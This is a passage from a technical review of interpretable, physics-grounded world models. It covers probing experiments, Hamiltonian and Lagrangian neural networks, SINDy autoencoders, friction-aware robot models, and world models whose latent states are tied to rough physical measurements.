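The wave experiment gives better evidence because it used two separately trained networks. A probe could hardly find the energy in the network that predicted the next state (R² of 0.13), while the R² was 0.99 in the network that had to output the energy. The figure in the table matches the second network, so the wave isn't really an example of a readable quantity going unused.

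A $\tau$ near zero doesn't show that the pendulum network has the wrong physics, either. A textbook simulation of a pendulum uses

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta + \omega\,\Delta t, \qquad \omega_{\text{next}} = \omega - g\sin\theta\,\Delta t,$$

and never calculates the energy. Conservation is a consequence of these equations, and a network that had learned them perfectly would have no use for $H$. Liao and Cao accept that predicting the next state from the full current state is the hardest case in which to find a use for energy. (Some architectures build conservation in, so that it can't be redundant.) The swap also creates an impossible pendulum, whose energy disagrees with its angle and speed, and there is no correct prediction for one of those.

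Total momentum behaved differently. It is a sum of velocities, which the network outputs directly, so changing it inside the network changes the output almost automatically. For two bodies joined by a spring, Liao and Cao report a $\tau$ of −1.02 in one place and −0.69 in another. A correlation can't be below −1, so at least one of these is a mistake. A more conservative calculation reduced the pendulum's 0.97 to 0.17, still clearly above zero, so the signs in this work are more trustworthy than the sizes.

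Their last experiment tested whether this matters in practice, using twelve models trained on a task with a shortcut that worked only on the training data. A probe found the relevant quantity in all twelve with an R² of 1.00. On data unlike the training data, six models failed, with an accuracy of 0.14, and the other six scored 1.00. The gap between the two values of $\tau$ was about −0.13 in the failing models and 0.66 in the others, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. Because the models formed two tight groups of six, this correlation shows little more than that the gap distinguished the groups. The probe did not distinguish them, so an engineer relying on it would have approved the six failing models.

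### A known law as the standard

The Doppler law makes a fairer test than energy, because a network can't predict a radar signal properly without something equivalent to speed. The network that Chen and colleagues studied receives the positions of 53 markers on a walking person and predicts the spectrum of the radar echo. Their framework, LAWFUL, checks in four steps whether the prediction follows the law:

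1. Take a recorded walk and multiply every marker's movement towards or away from the radar by a factor $\alpha$, leaving its sideways movement alone.
2. Run the network on the altered walk and reduce the predicted spectrum to its average frequency, weighted by power.
3. Calculate from the Doppler formula what the average should be.
4. Compare how the two averages change as $\alpha$ runs from −1.16 to 1.16, the range of speeds that the radar can resolve. Negative values reverse the direction.

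If $m_f(\alpha)$ is the network's response to the change, $m_g(\alpha)$ is the response that the law requires and $\bar m_g$ is the average of the latter, the score is

$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_\alpha \big(m_f(\alpha)-m_g(\alpha)\big)^2}{\sum_\alpha \big(m_g(\alpha)-\bar m_g\big)^2}.$$

The network scored 0.988 out of 1. It also responded very little to scaling only the sideways movement, which should have almost no effect on the echo.

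To find the parts of the network responsible, Chen and colleagues ran it on the original walk while copying in the activity of selected components from the altered one. Nine of the eighteen components were enough to recover 91 per cent of the score. When they copied in everything except those nine, the agreement collapsed.

Seven of the nine belong to the part of the network that combines different moments in time. Before that part, a linear probe recovered almost no information about speed (R² of 0.019). None of the selected attention heads, the units that determine which moments to combine, scored above 0.213 on its own, but together they reached 0.761. Copying only the heads' selection of moments preserved much more of the response than copying only the information they passed on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network estimates speed by comparing positions at different times, using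 short gaps for fast movement and longer gaps for slow movement.

In this case, training for prediction was enough to produce behaviour that follows the law, even though the data contained no speeds. This is probably because a radar spectrum is very nearly a chart of how fast the parts of the body are moving, so predicting one requires working out those speeds. The test covered only one linear law, changed the speed of the whole body at once and measured only the average frequency. The network stopped following the law outside the radar's range. Chen and colleagues found the components that matter, but not a variable that an operator could set to a chosen speed, such as 1.5 metres per second.

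### Inputs, targets and what becomes readable

Tan and colleagues examined the effect of the prediction target more directly. In their pushing simulation, stiffness could be read from a model only when the model had to predict touch. This is because, as with the two blocks, a network minimizes its loss by predicting the average outcome given what it has observed, so information about stiffness helps only if it changes that average. Stiffness strongly affects the peak force of an impact but barely affects where the object goes.

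They confirmed this by reducing the loss weight on moments of contact. As the weight went from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

The same reasoning applies to time. An object's velocity hardly changes the next video frame, but it makes a large difference sixteen frames later. Models that predicted only one frame ahead gave an R² of 0.30 for velocity. When models also predicted four and sixteen frames ahead, the R² rose to 0.64.

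They then trained models on recordings from a real robot arm and tried to read the force at its wrist during tasks that the models had not seen:

| Model receives | Model must predict | R², current force | R², force 0.4 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Latent state | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Image | Latent state, arm pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Image, arm pose, force | Latent state | −0.16 | −0.10 |
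| Image, arm pose, force | Latent state, arm pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Image, arm pose, force | Nothing (untrained) | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where training without force as a target made the force unreadable to a probe. A probe can read the force from an untrained network, which passes its inputs on in scrambled form. In the simulation, training a model to predict touch was enough even when it had no touch input, but on the real robot the model needed force as both input and target. Perhaps a small grey camera image shows too little of how hard an arm is pressing.

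A model can be missing even an obvious variable. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on images of a simulated robot arm and found that probes could barely recover the angle of the arm's gripper. The correlation between the probes' estimates and the true angle was at most 0.11. It rose to 0.98 when they made the robot's own measurements a training target.

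But a low probe score doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. A linear probe recovered drag poorly from one of Tan and colleagues' models, yet the model's predicted glides shortened with increasing drag at 1.04 times the correct rate. In their model with extra targets for the physical properties, described earlier, probes recovered the properties well, but the predictions didn't depend on them correctly.

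### Remedies other than an interpretability objective

These experiments support the idea that designers should act during training, because what a network has to predict affects which quantities it represents and which it uses. They don't show that designers must add an objective for interpretability, because Liu and colleagues obtained a readable force by shortening the network's memory, and Tan and colleagues obtained a better velocity by predicting further ahead.

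Sometimes a better input alone can improve a world model's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that world models trained on images recovered positions well but velocities poorly. In a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, they gave TD-MPC2 the true velocities at the start of each forecast. Agreement between the latent state it predicted ten steps ahead and the one it later inferred for that step rose from 30 to 81 per cent, but its score on the task hardly changed.

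These changes don't make the network store each quantity separately. *DSReg* (2026) describes a theoretical result for one family of latent world models. Under certain statistical assumptions, training recovers the full state of the world, but only up to a linear transformation. For a pendulum with angle $\theta$ and speed $\omega$, the network might store $\theta+\omega$ in one number and $\theta-\omega$ in another. A probe would recover both quantities perfectly, but an operator who changed only the first number would alter both the angle and the speed.

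Tan and colleagues also tried the obvious interpretability objective, a loss term that requires the model to output mass, drag and stiffness. In a single training run, the term raised the R² for mass from 0.30 to 0.73 and for stiffness from 0.49 to 0.92, but it did not make the model better at predicting what a push would do. A model trained with the term scored 0.97, compared with 0.85 for a similar model without it, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting that the push has no effect.

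Changing the forecasting objective helped much more. They froze the model that had extra targets for the physical properties and trained a new forecasting part on the difference between what happens when an object is pushed and when it is left alone, starting from the same state. The error was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for a part trained in the usual way to predict the future latent state. This method required the simulator to run every event with and without the push, which a real laboratory can only approximate.

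They did the same with a model that had never been trained on the extra targets, and its error was also 0.19. The two were equally accurate because mass accounted for only a small part of the variation in these pushes. But the predicted effect of a push varied with mass at 60 per cent of the true rate in the first model and at 6 per cent in the second, so the second model's forecasts barely depended on the object's mass.

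## Networks built around an equation of motion

Tan and colleagues made an object's mass readable by adding a training target, but the forecasts still didn't depend on the mass properly. A more direct approach is to write the form of a physical law into the network and leave only the law's content to training. The apartment model with its non-negative heating coefficients did this for a few effects. Other researchers have done it for whole laws of motion since at least 2019, first with springs and pendulums and more recently with an industrial robot and large video models.

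### A network that outputs an energy

For a frictionless system, physicists can derive all the motion from a single function $H(q,p)$, called the Hamiltonian, which is usually the total energy. Here $q$ is position and $p$ is momentum, which for a simple object is mass times velocity. The motion follows from how $H$ changes with each of them:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

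For a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, $H = \tfrac12(q^2+p^2)$. The equations then give $dq/dt = p$ and $dp/dt = -q$, so the spring pulls back in proportion to how far it has stretched.

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to play the part of $H$. It receives $q$ and $p$ and outputs one number. The training software differentiates that number with respect to the inputs, and the loss compares the derivatives with the observed rates of change:

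$$L = \left\|\frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial p} - \frac{dq}{dt}\right\| + \left\|\frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial q} + \frac{dp}{dt}\right\|.$$

The training data contain no energies. For comparison, the paper also trains an ordinary network to output the two rates directly. It then uses each network to simulate the motion from a starting state and measures the squared error in the total energy along the way. All values below are in thousandths.

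| System | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring (simulated) | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Pendulum (simulated) | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Pendulum (real) | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Pendulum (simulated images) | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

The real pendulum has a little friction, which this network can't represent. That is probably why the network fitted the individual measurements almost three times worse than the ordinary network did. Its energy error was still 28 times smaller, although the test used only the last fifth of a single recording.

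In the version trained on images, an encoder compresses two successive frames into two numbers, the Hamiltonian network moves those numbers forward in time, and a decoder converts the results back into frames. One additional loss term trains the decoder to reproduce the frames, and another pushes the second number towards the change in the first between frames, so that the pair behaves like a position and a momentum. *Hamiltonian Generative Networks* (2019) points out that this design relied on knowing in advance that a pendulum needs exactly two numbers.

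A person can read an energy from such a network and can also change it. This energy can differ from the true energy by a constant, which doesn't affect the motion because only differences in energy do. When Greydanus and colleagues moved the image model's latent state in the direction that raises $H$, the simulated pendulum swung with more energy. They suggest using this to ask what would happen if someone pushed the pendulum, but they didn't compare the result with a pendulum that had been pushed.

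### A small error in an oscillator

Suppose an ordinary network has learned the spring almost perfectly, with an error of $0.01q$ in the velocity:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = p + 0.01q, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -q.$$

The true energy $E = \tfrac12(q^2+p^2)$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = q\,\frac{dq}{dt} + p\,\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.01\,q^2.$$

Over a full swing, $q^2$ averages to $E$, so the energy grows by about 1 per cent per unit of time. After 100 units, or about 16 swings, it has grown by a factor of $e$, roughly 2.7.

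A Hamiltonian network can't make this error by itself. To get a velocity of $p + 0.01q$, its $H$ must contain the term $0.01qp$, and that term also adds $-0.01p$ to the force. Whatever function the network has learned, its value stays constant along the motion it predicts:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0,$$

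provided the computer follows that motion exactly. In this example the network conserves $E + 0.01qp$ instead of $E$. Since $qp$ is never larger in size than $E$, the true energy stays within about 1 per cent of a fixed value.

The spring is a favourable case because its motion repeats. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, simulated pendulums made of several links or springs. The Hamiltonian networks forecast the motion better than ordinary networks. But among networks with equally accurate forecasts, the Hamiltonian ones were no better at conserving the true energy. One reason is that the loss constrains only the slopes of $H$, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in $H$.

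They also tested what made the forecasts better. Adding a penalty that pushed an ordinary network towards Hamiltonian structure made almost no difference. Forecasts improved when they built in the rule that position changes at the rate given by the velocity, which left the network only the acceleration to learn. With this rule alone, ordinary networks matched the Hamiltonian ones on many systems. The Hamiltonian networks still did better on systems described by angles, because the formula for the energy is then much simpler than the formulas for the accelerations. Finzi, Wang and Wilson (2020), in *Simplifying Hamiltonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks via Explicit Constraints*, had already found that replacing angles with ordinary spatial coordinates, and enforcing the rod lengths as separate constraints, made learning about 100 times more accurate and data-efficient.

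Most of the improvement in prediction seems to come from specifying which variable is the velocity. A designer who also wants an energy function needs another reason for it, such as reading the energy or using it in a controller.

### Learning the coordinate and the equation together

A person can plot the energy function a Hamiltonian network learns but can't write it as a short formula, because the function is itself a neural network. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) wanted an equation short enough to read. They built on SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which starts from a library of candidate terms such as $z$, $z^2$ and $\sin z$ and looks for the few whose weighted sum reproduces the observed rates of change.

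SINDy needs the right coordinates, as *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) explains with a pendulum. With length and gravity both set to 1, the angle obeys $\ddot\theta = -\sin\theta$, where two dots mean acceleration. If a camera records the horizontal and vertical positions $x$ and $y$ of the weight instead, the same motion becomes

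$$\ddot x = xy - x(\dot x^2 + \dot y^2),$$

with a second equation for $y$. The brightness of a pixel in a video has no short equation at all.

Champion and colleagues therefore trained a network to find the coordinate and the equation together. An encoder $\varphi$ turns each frame $x$ into a few numbers $z$, and a decoder $\psi$ turns them back into a frame. The equation is $\dot z = \Theta(z)\,\Xi$, where $\Theta$ is the library and $\Xi$ holds the coefficients. The loss has four terms:

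$$L = \|x-\psi(z)\|^2 + \lambda_1\|\dot x - \nabla\psi(z)\,\Theta(z)\Xi\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\nabla\varphi(x)\,\dot x - \Theta(z)\Xi\|^2 + \lambda_3\|\Xi\|_1.$$

- The first term requires $z$ to contain enough information to redraw the frame.
- The second requires the equation, passed through the decoder, to predict how the pixels change.
- The third requires the equation to predict how $z$ changes. By itself, it would reward an encoder for shrinking $z$ towards zero, but the second term measures the error in pixels and so removes that shortcut.
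- The fourth adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which favours equations with few terms.

At regular intervals, training also permanently deletes any term whose coefficient has fallen below 0.1. Near the end, it drops the fourth term and refines the coefficients that remain.

Training an encoder only to reconstruct frames does not favour the pendulum's angle $\theta$ over a stretched version of it, such as $\theta + \theta^3$. The equation of motion is longer for the stretched version, so the other terms in the training loss favour the angle.

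The test used simulated video of a pendulum, with frames 51 pixels square. The model had one latent variable and a library of polynomials and a sine. Because a pendulum's law gives an acceleration, the test used second derivatives instead of first derivatives. Five of ten training runs recovered $\ddot z = -\sin z$. One found a linear oscillation, which is a good approximation only for small swings, and the other four found equations with two terms. The five correct runs had the lowest errors, so a researcher who didn't know the answer could have picked one of them.

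The sine also fixes the scale of the coordinate. If $z$ were twice the angle, the equation would be $\ddot z = -2\sin(z/2)$, and the library has no $\sin(z/2)$ term. An operator should therefore be able to set $z$ to 0.5 and see the decoder draw a pendulum half a radian from vertical, although Champion and colleagues didn't try this.

Their experiment with a simulated spiral wave had a less clear result. Three runs found a linear oscillation and six a nonlinear one, with similar errors on the test data. All the data came from one starting condition, and a single steady oscillation can satisfy both kinds of equation. Intervening on the physical system by starting the wave with a different strength might have distinguished the two equations.

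This method gives a readable equation, but only for $z$. Champion and colleagues concede that the network linking the pixels to $z$ is as hard to interpret as any other. The method also needed nearly noise-free data and a library chosen in advance. Later work has loosened both requirements. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) recovered the pendulum equation from 14 seconds of real video and estimated gravity at 9.876 m/s² (the true value is about 9.81). *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates noise from signal, and *AutoSINDy* (2026) builds the library automatically.

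### Friction, and the speeds that sensors measure

In a double pendulum or a robot arm, the momentum of one joint depends on the position and speed of the others, so sensors that measure angles and speeds can't measure it directly. Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by training a network to learn the Lagrangian, kinetic minus potential energy, as a function of position and velocity. The acceleration can be calculated from its derivatives. On a simulated double pendulum, their network fitted accelerations about as well as an ordinary network, but its energy error over 100 steps averaged 0.4 per cent of the maximum potential energy, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary network. On a simulated particle moving near the speed of light, a Hamiltonian network failed when given velocity instead of momentum, while the Lagrangian network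 succeeded.

This design also leaves out friction, and even a very small amount is enough to make it perform worse. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) simulated a double pendulum with 5 per cent of the friction in their laboratory's real one. The torque from friction was about one fifty-thousandth of the torque from gravity, yet the Lagrangian network lost all of its advantage over a network with no energy function.

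Their remedy gives friction its own part of the network:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + c(q,\dot q) + \nabla V(q) = \tau - D(q,\dot q)\,\dot q.$$

The mass matrix $M$ describes how hard each joint is to accelerate in a given pose, and $c$ follows from it. $V$ is the potential energy, $\tau$ is the torque applied by the motors and $D$ describes friction. The architecture keeps $D$ positive, so friction can only remove energy.

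This restriction lets the parts keep their meanings. An earlier design had an unrestricted network in place of the friction term. That network could represent all of the physics while the mass matrix stayed at 1 and the potential energy at 0. The model would still predict well, but the parts labelled "mass" and "energy" would have no physical meaning. Seabourne and Cicirello prove that if the friction force is zero at rest, only one $M$, one friction force and one $V$ (up to a constant) can produce a given relation between torque and motion. The proof assumes that the relation is known exactly for every position, speed and acceleration, so it offers no guarantee for limited, noisy data.

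Finding the absolute values of $M$, $V$ and $D$ also requires known torques. If the machine moves freely, doubling all three leaves the motion unchanged, just as the mass of a sliding block cancels out. So even with the right law built into the network, a designer may have to apply a known torque to the machine to find its mass.

They tested the design on a real double pendulum, with five recordings of under 12 seconds each for training. Its forecasts lasted an average of 1.75 seconds before the lower arm was half a turn out, compared with 1.64 for the unrestricted design, 1.51 for the frictionless one and 1.48 for a network with no energy function. They then trained models to calculate the torques behind the movements of a six-jointed industrial robot:

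| Model | R² for torque |
|---|---|
| Separate friction term | 0.888 |
| No built-in physics | 0.881 |
| Separate friction term, with formulas for $M$ and $V$ | 0.884 |
| Separate friction term, with formulas for everything | 0.815 |
| Unrestricted force network | 0.744 |
| Linear model | 0.620 |
| No friction | 0.575 |

The structure cost no accuracy on the robot, but it didn't add much either. The wrong structure was worse than none.

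For the two rows with formulas, they used SINDy's regression to replace parts of the trained network with short expressions. Replacing $M$ and $V$ with polynomials lost almost no accuracy. The polynomials are readable, but they approximate functions that engineers know to consist mainly of sines and cosines, so they may fail in poses unlike those in the data. Friction was harder to simplify, and replacing it with a constant plus a term proportional to speed lost 7 percentage points. The R² values measure only how well the network predicts torque, so they don't establish that the learned $M$ matches the robot's real masses. The design doesn't cover friction that depends on the past, as when a joint sticks before it moves.

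Even a model that handles friction can learn a different function from the one its designer expects. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) gave a Hamiltonian network time as an extra input, which allowed it to predict a damped system. The network learned the true Hamiltonian in one of two settings, but in the other it learned the sum of kinetic and potential energy, which differs from the Hamiltonian when there is damping.

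### Motors, contact and unknown coordinates

Motors are fairly easy to add. The port-Hamiltonian form, which *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) uses, changes the equation for momentum to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} - D\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} + G(q)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the command and $G$ converts it into a force. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* describes a version of this approach tested on ground vehicles and quadrotors.

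Contact is harder because a collision changes an object's velocity almost instantly, and a smooth energy function can't produce such a jump. In *Extending Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Differentiable Contact Models*, Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty (2021) added a separate model of collisions and friction, and learned the contact properties together with those of the moving objects. They demonstrated their method on simulated systems in two and three dimensions.

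For video of a robot at work, nobody can say in advance how many coordinates the scene needs or what they should be. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) learns the coordinates during training. It maps the latent state of each of three large video models for robots to learned "positions" and "momenta". A learned $H$ with damping moves these forward in time, and a second mapping converts them back to the model's original latent state. This raised one model's success rate on simulated household tasks by a relative 2.7 per cent. For each of the other two, it improved one score for predictions of real robot recordings, by 9.7 and 8.4 per cent.

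These latent variables are positions and momenta only in the sense that they obey equations of the right form. No measurement ties them to the robot's joints or to the objects in front of it, and $H$ isn't in joules. The equations restrict how the latent state can change, but they don't give an engineer a variable that can be read as the mass of a cup or set to a new value.

*HaM-World* (2026) examines a learned energy $H$ of this kind in a simulated running robot. Commands with a larger "push" more often moved the latent state from one energy level to another. The paper defines "push" as the command multiplied by the slope of $H$ with respect to momentum, which is the rate at which the command changes $H$. The result therefore follows almost directly from the equations and would be expected even if $H$ were unrelated to the robot's real energy. To give such variables a physical meaning,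 a designer has to tie them to measurements, even approximate ones.

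## World models whose internal state is tied to measured quantities

For machines that see through cameras, the most direct version of this proposal comes from Ivan Ruchkin's group at the University of Florida. The group uses rough ranges for physical quantities to give the numbers inside a world model a physical meaning. For example, an engineer watching a cart through a camera may not know its exact position, but can often say that it is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres along its track. *Towards Physically Interpretable World Models* (Mao and Ruchkin, 2024) presents a model built this way. Peper and colleagues later set out the group's general approach, distinguishing "physically informed" models, which use physics to learn better, from "physically interpretable" ones, whose internal numbers also have an explicit physical meaning.

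### Four principles and a small test of each

Peper and colleagues propose four principles:

1. Split the latent state by function. For a car, one group of numbers could describe the physics of the car and its surroundings, another its interactions with other road users, and a third whatever else the picture contains. Each group has its own encoder and its own term in the loss.
2. Make the latent state change correctly when the picture changes. If $f$ shifts the picture sideways and $g$ adds the same shift to the latent position, the loss includes $\|\mathrm{enc}(f(x)) - g(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|^2$. For a change that shouldn't matter, such as a cloudier sky, $g$ leaves the latent state alone.
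3. Fit the training to whatever labels exist. Where positions have only rough labels, for example, the loss can include a smoothness term, $\sum_t \|p_t - 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2}\|^2$.
4. Divide the predicted picture among several small decoders, each of which draws one region.

The expression inside the smoothness term is roughly the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step, so a large weight on this term would also smooth away a real collision or an emergency stop.

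They tested the principles on two simulated games. In CartPole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Lunar Lander, the controller fires engines to land a small spacecraft. The baseline was a world model with 64 latent numbers, and training tied only the first few to physical quantities. Giving the physical state its own encoder reduced the error in predicted states, mainly over longer forecasts. Training on shifted and rotated pictures reduced the error at every forecast length, as did estimating the missing speed labels from successive positions and angles.

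The fourth principle is meant to help with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system stays within stated limits, which becomes harder as networks grow. Three small decoders had 28 per cent fewer parameters than the single decoder in CartPole and 78 per cent fewer in Lunar Lander, but the error in the reconstructed images rose by 81 and 63 per cent. Peper and colleagues call the quality comparable, which is fair for CartPole, where a visual similarity score stayed above 0.995 out of 1, but not for Lunar Lander, where it fell from 0.87 to 0.63. The small decoders also received the exact physical state, while the single decoder received a learned one. The experiment did not include a proof of safety, so it shows only that the networks can be made smaller with some loss of accuracy.

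### From a picture to a named state

Mao and Ruchkin's Physically Interpretable World Model has two goals. If $y_t$ is the picture at time $t$, $x_t$ is the true physical state and $E$ is the encoder, the first is to make

$$\|x_t - E(y_t)\|^2$$

as small as possible, so that the encoder's output is the state. The second is to do the same for

$$\|x_{t+k} - z_{t+k}\|^2,$$

where $z_{t+k}$ is the state that the model predicts $k$ steps ahead. Comparing pictures wouldn't be enough. A pole leaning at 11 degrees looks much like one at 13, but the standard version of CartPole counts only the second as a failure.

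The model makes a forecast in four steps:

1. A vision encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors and replaces each one with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, called a codebook. This is known as quantising. The picture is now a sequence of code numbers.
2. A physical encoder, which is a small transformer, reads the code numbers and outputs the quantities that a single picture can show, such as position and angle.
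3. A dynamics layer takes two successive estimates, which together reveal the speed, and calculates the next state from them and the action.
4. A physical decoder turns the predicted state back into code numbers, and a vision decoder draws the picture. The machine's existing controller then chooses its next action from that picture, and the cycle repeats.

The designer writes the dynamics layer's equations in advance and leaves only their constants to training. One of the tasks is Donkey Car, a simulated racing car. Its equations treat the car as a bicycle, whose heading $\theta$ changes according to

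$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta + \frac{v}{L}\tan(\delta)\,\tau.$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle, $\tau$ the time step and $L$ the effective length of the car, the only constant the model has to learn.

Every forecast in this design is computed from the named state, so it has to depend on the pole's angle, whereas the forecasts of Tan and colleagues' model were largely unaffected by mass. If an operator overwrites the angle, the equations determine the states that follow. The predicted picture can still be wrong if the decoder draws the new angle badly.

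### What the loss rewards

Training begins with the vision encoder and decoder. If $e$ is the codebook vector nearest to the encoder's output $z$, and $\hat y$ is the redrawn picture, their loss is

$$L_{\text{VQ}} = \|y-\hat y\|^2 + \beta_1\|\mathrm{sg}[z]-e\|^2 + \beta_2\|z-\mathrm{sg}[e]\|^2.$$

The first term rewards an accurate picture. The symbol sg marks a quantity that the training software treats as fixed, so the second term moves the codebook vector towards the encoder's output and the third moves the output towards the codebook vector.

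The full model then has the loss

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{state}} + L_{\text{latent}} + L_{\text{dyn}}).$$

- $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared difference between the predicted picture and the real one.
- $L_{\text{state}}$ is the squared difference between the physical encoder's estimate and a label for the current state.
- $L_{\text{latent}}$ penalises the physical decoder when its code numbers differ from those of the real picture.
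- $L_{\text{dyn}}$ is the squared difference between the predicted state and a label for the future state.

The labels are where the ranges come in. For each quantity, training draws a random value $\tilde x$ from its range $[a,b]$, with every value equally likely, and uses that as the label. If $m$ is the midpoint of the range and $\hat x$ is the model's estimate, the average penalty over many draws is

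$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat x-\tilde x)^2 = (\hat x-m)^2 + \frac{(b-a)^2}{12}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so the loss pulls the estimate towards the middle of the range rather than treating every value inside it as equally good. This works well if the ranges are too high as often as they are too low, because the errors cancel over many pictures. But if a badly mounted camera always puts the cart 5 centimetres too far to the right, the model will learn that error.

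Mao and Ruchkin made their ranges from the simulator's true states. Each was 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent as wide as the quantity's full range, with its centre shifted at random. Random errors like these cancel most easily. The labels were also plentiful, since each task had 60,000 recorded runs of at least 50 steps, or at least three million steps.

### How well the model predicted

The main comparison was with models that received the same labels but lacked either the equations or the separate physical encoder. These are the errors in the predicted state 30 steps ahead, with exact labels:

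| Encoder | Predictor | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, continuous | LSTM | 7.67 | 0.335 | 1.93 |
| Single, continuous | Known equations | 2.63 | 0.035 | 0.329 |
| Quantised | Transformer | 4.36 | 0.362 | 0.607 |
| Quantised, with separate physical encoder | Known equations | 1.27 | 0.036 | 0.106 |

The equations made the largest difference. With the same encoder, replacing the LSTM with known equations cut the error by 66 to 90 per cent. The LSTM is a weak baseline in CartPole, where its error was already 7.65 after 10 steps, but the equations also had much lower error than the transformer in every task.

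The full design then cut the error by about half in CartPole and two thirds in Donkey Car compared with the single encoder using the same equations, but made no real difference in Lunar Lander. Mao and Ruchkin report that their model also estimated the current state more accurately than the alternatives, especially in Donkey Car. With the widest ranges, its errors after 30 steps rose to 2.15, 0.083 and 0.296, still lower than the transformer's errors with exact labels. The rough labels therefore did some harm, but much less than leaving out the equations.

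Errors also grew with time. In CartPole, the error rose from 0.52 after 10 steps to 1.27 after 30. Mao and Ruchkin attribute part of this to small errors in estimating the state from pictures. A step in the standard CartPole simulator lasts 0.02 seconds. If the model estimates the cart's position a centimetre too low in one picture and a centimetre too high in the next, it overestimates the speed by a metre per second, and after 30 steps the predicted cart is about 60 centimetres too far along. Mao and Ruchkin suggest combining estimates from more pictures to reduce these errors.

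### Masses that are right only in proportion

Mao and Ruchkin also compared the learned constants with the simulators' true ones. With exact labels, their model put the car's effective length at 3.684 (the true value is 3.68) and the lander's main engine power at 13.1 (the true value is 13). With the widest ranges, the errors were about 4 and 7 per cent. The results for CartPole are less straightforward:

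| Constant | True value | Exact labels | 2.5% ranges | 5% ranges | 10% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole length | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pole mass | 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Cart mass | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Force of a push | 10.0 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 13.3 |

The length is right every time, but both masses and the force are too large, and by almost the same factor in each column. The equations explain why. They first calculate

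$$A = \frac{F + m_p\,l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{m_p+m_c},$$

where $F$ is the force, $m_p$ and $m_c$ are the masses of the pole and cart, and $l$ is the pole length. The accelerations are then

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - A\cos\theta}{l\left(\frac43 - \frac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{m_p+m_c}\right)}, \qquad \ddot x = A - \frac{m_p\,l\,\ddot\theta\cos\theta}{m_p+m_c}.$$

The force and the two masses appear only in ratios to the total mass. Multiplying all three by 1.27 doesn't change the motion, so the factor can't be recovered from recordings of it. Seabourne and Cicirello found the same identifiability problem in machines with unknown torques. Mao and Ruchkin's model ended up closer to the right scale than the single-encoder models, whose cart masses were above 5 with exact labels, but their claim that it avoids the scaling ambiguity is too strong. The baselines also got the pole length wrong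 by a factor of about five, which the ambiguity doesn't explain.

This doesn't affect the forecasts, but it could mislead someone reading the constants. An engineer who took the force to be 14.1 newtons would be wrong by 41 per cent. Weighing the cart would determine all three values.

### Whether to separate vision from physics

Mao and Ruchkin used a separate physical encoder because a handful of physical numbers can't hold everything needed to reconstruct an image, and because when one encoder produces both physical and visual numbers, information about each can leak into the other. They also tried to give the codebook vectors a physical meaning, but the model then used only a few of the 512 vectors during training, and they left that version out of their main experiments.

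The table of prediction errors can't settle whether separation is what helped, because the full design also quantises its latent state. In a later revision, Mao and Ruchkin compared all four combinations. They showed the redrawn pictures to the original controller and measured how well it still chose its actions. With exact labels, the results were:

| Design | CartPole, correct actions | Lunar Lander, correct actions | Donkey Car, error in action |
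|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder, continuous | 98.0% | 93.0% | 0.12 |
| One encoder, quantised | 95.0% | 85.5% | 0.21 |
| Separate encoders, continuous | 95.5% | 86.2% | 0.15 |
| Separate encoders, quantised | 97.2% | 91.5% | 0.15 |

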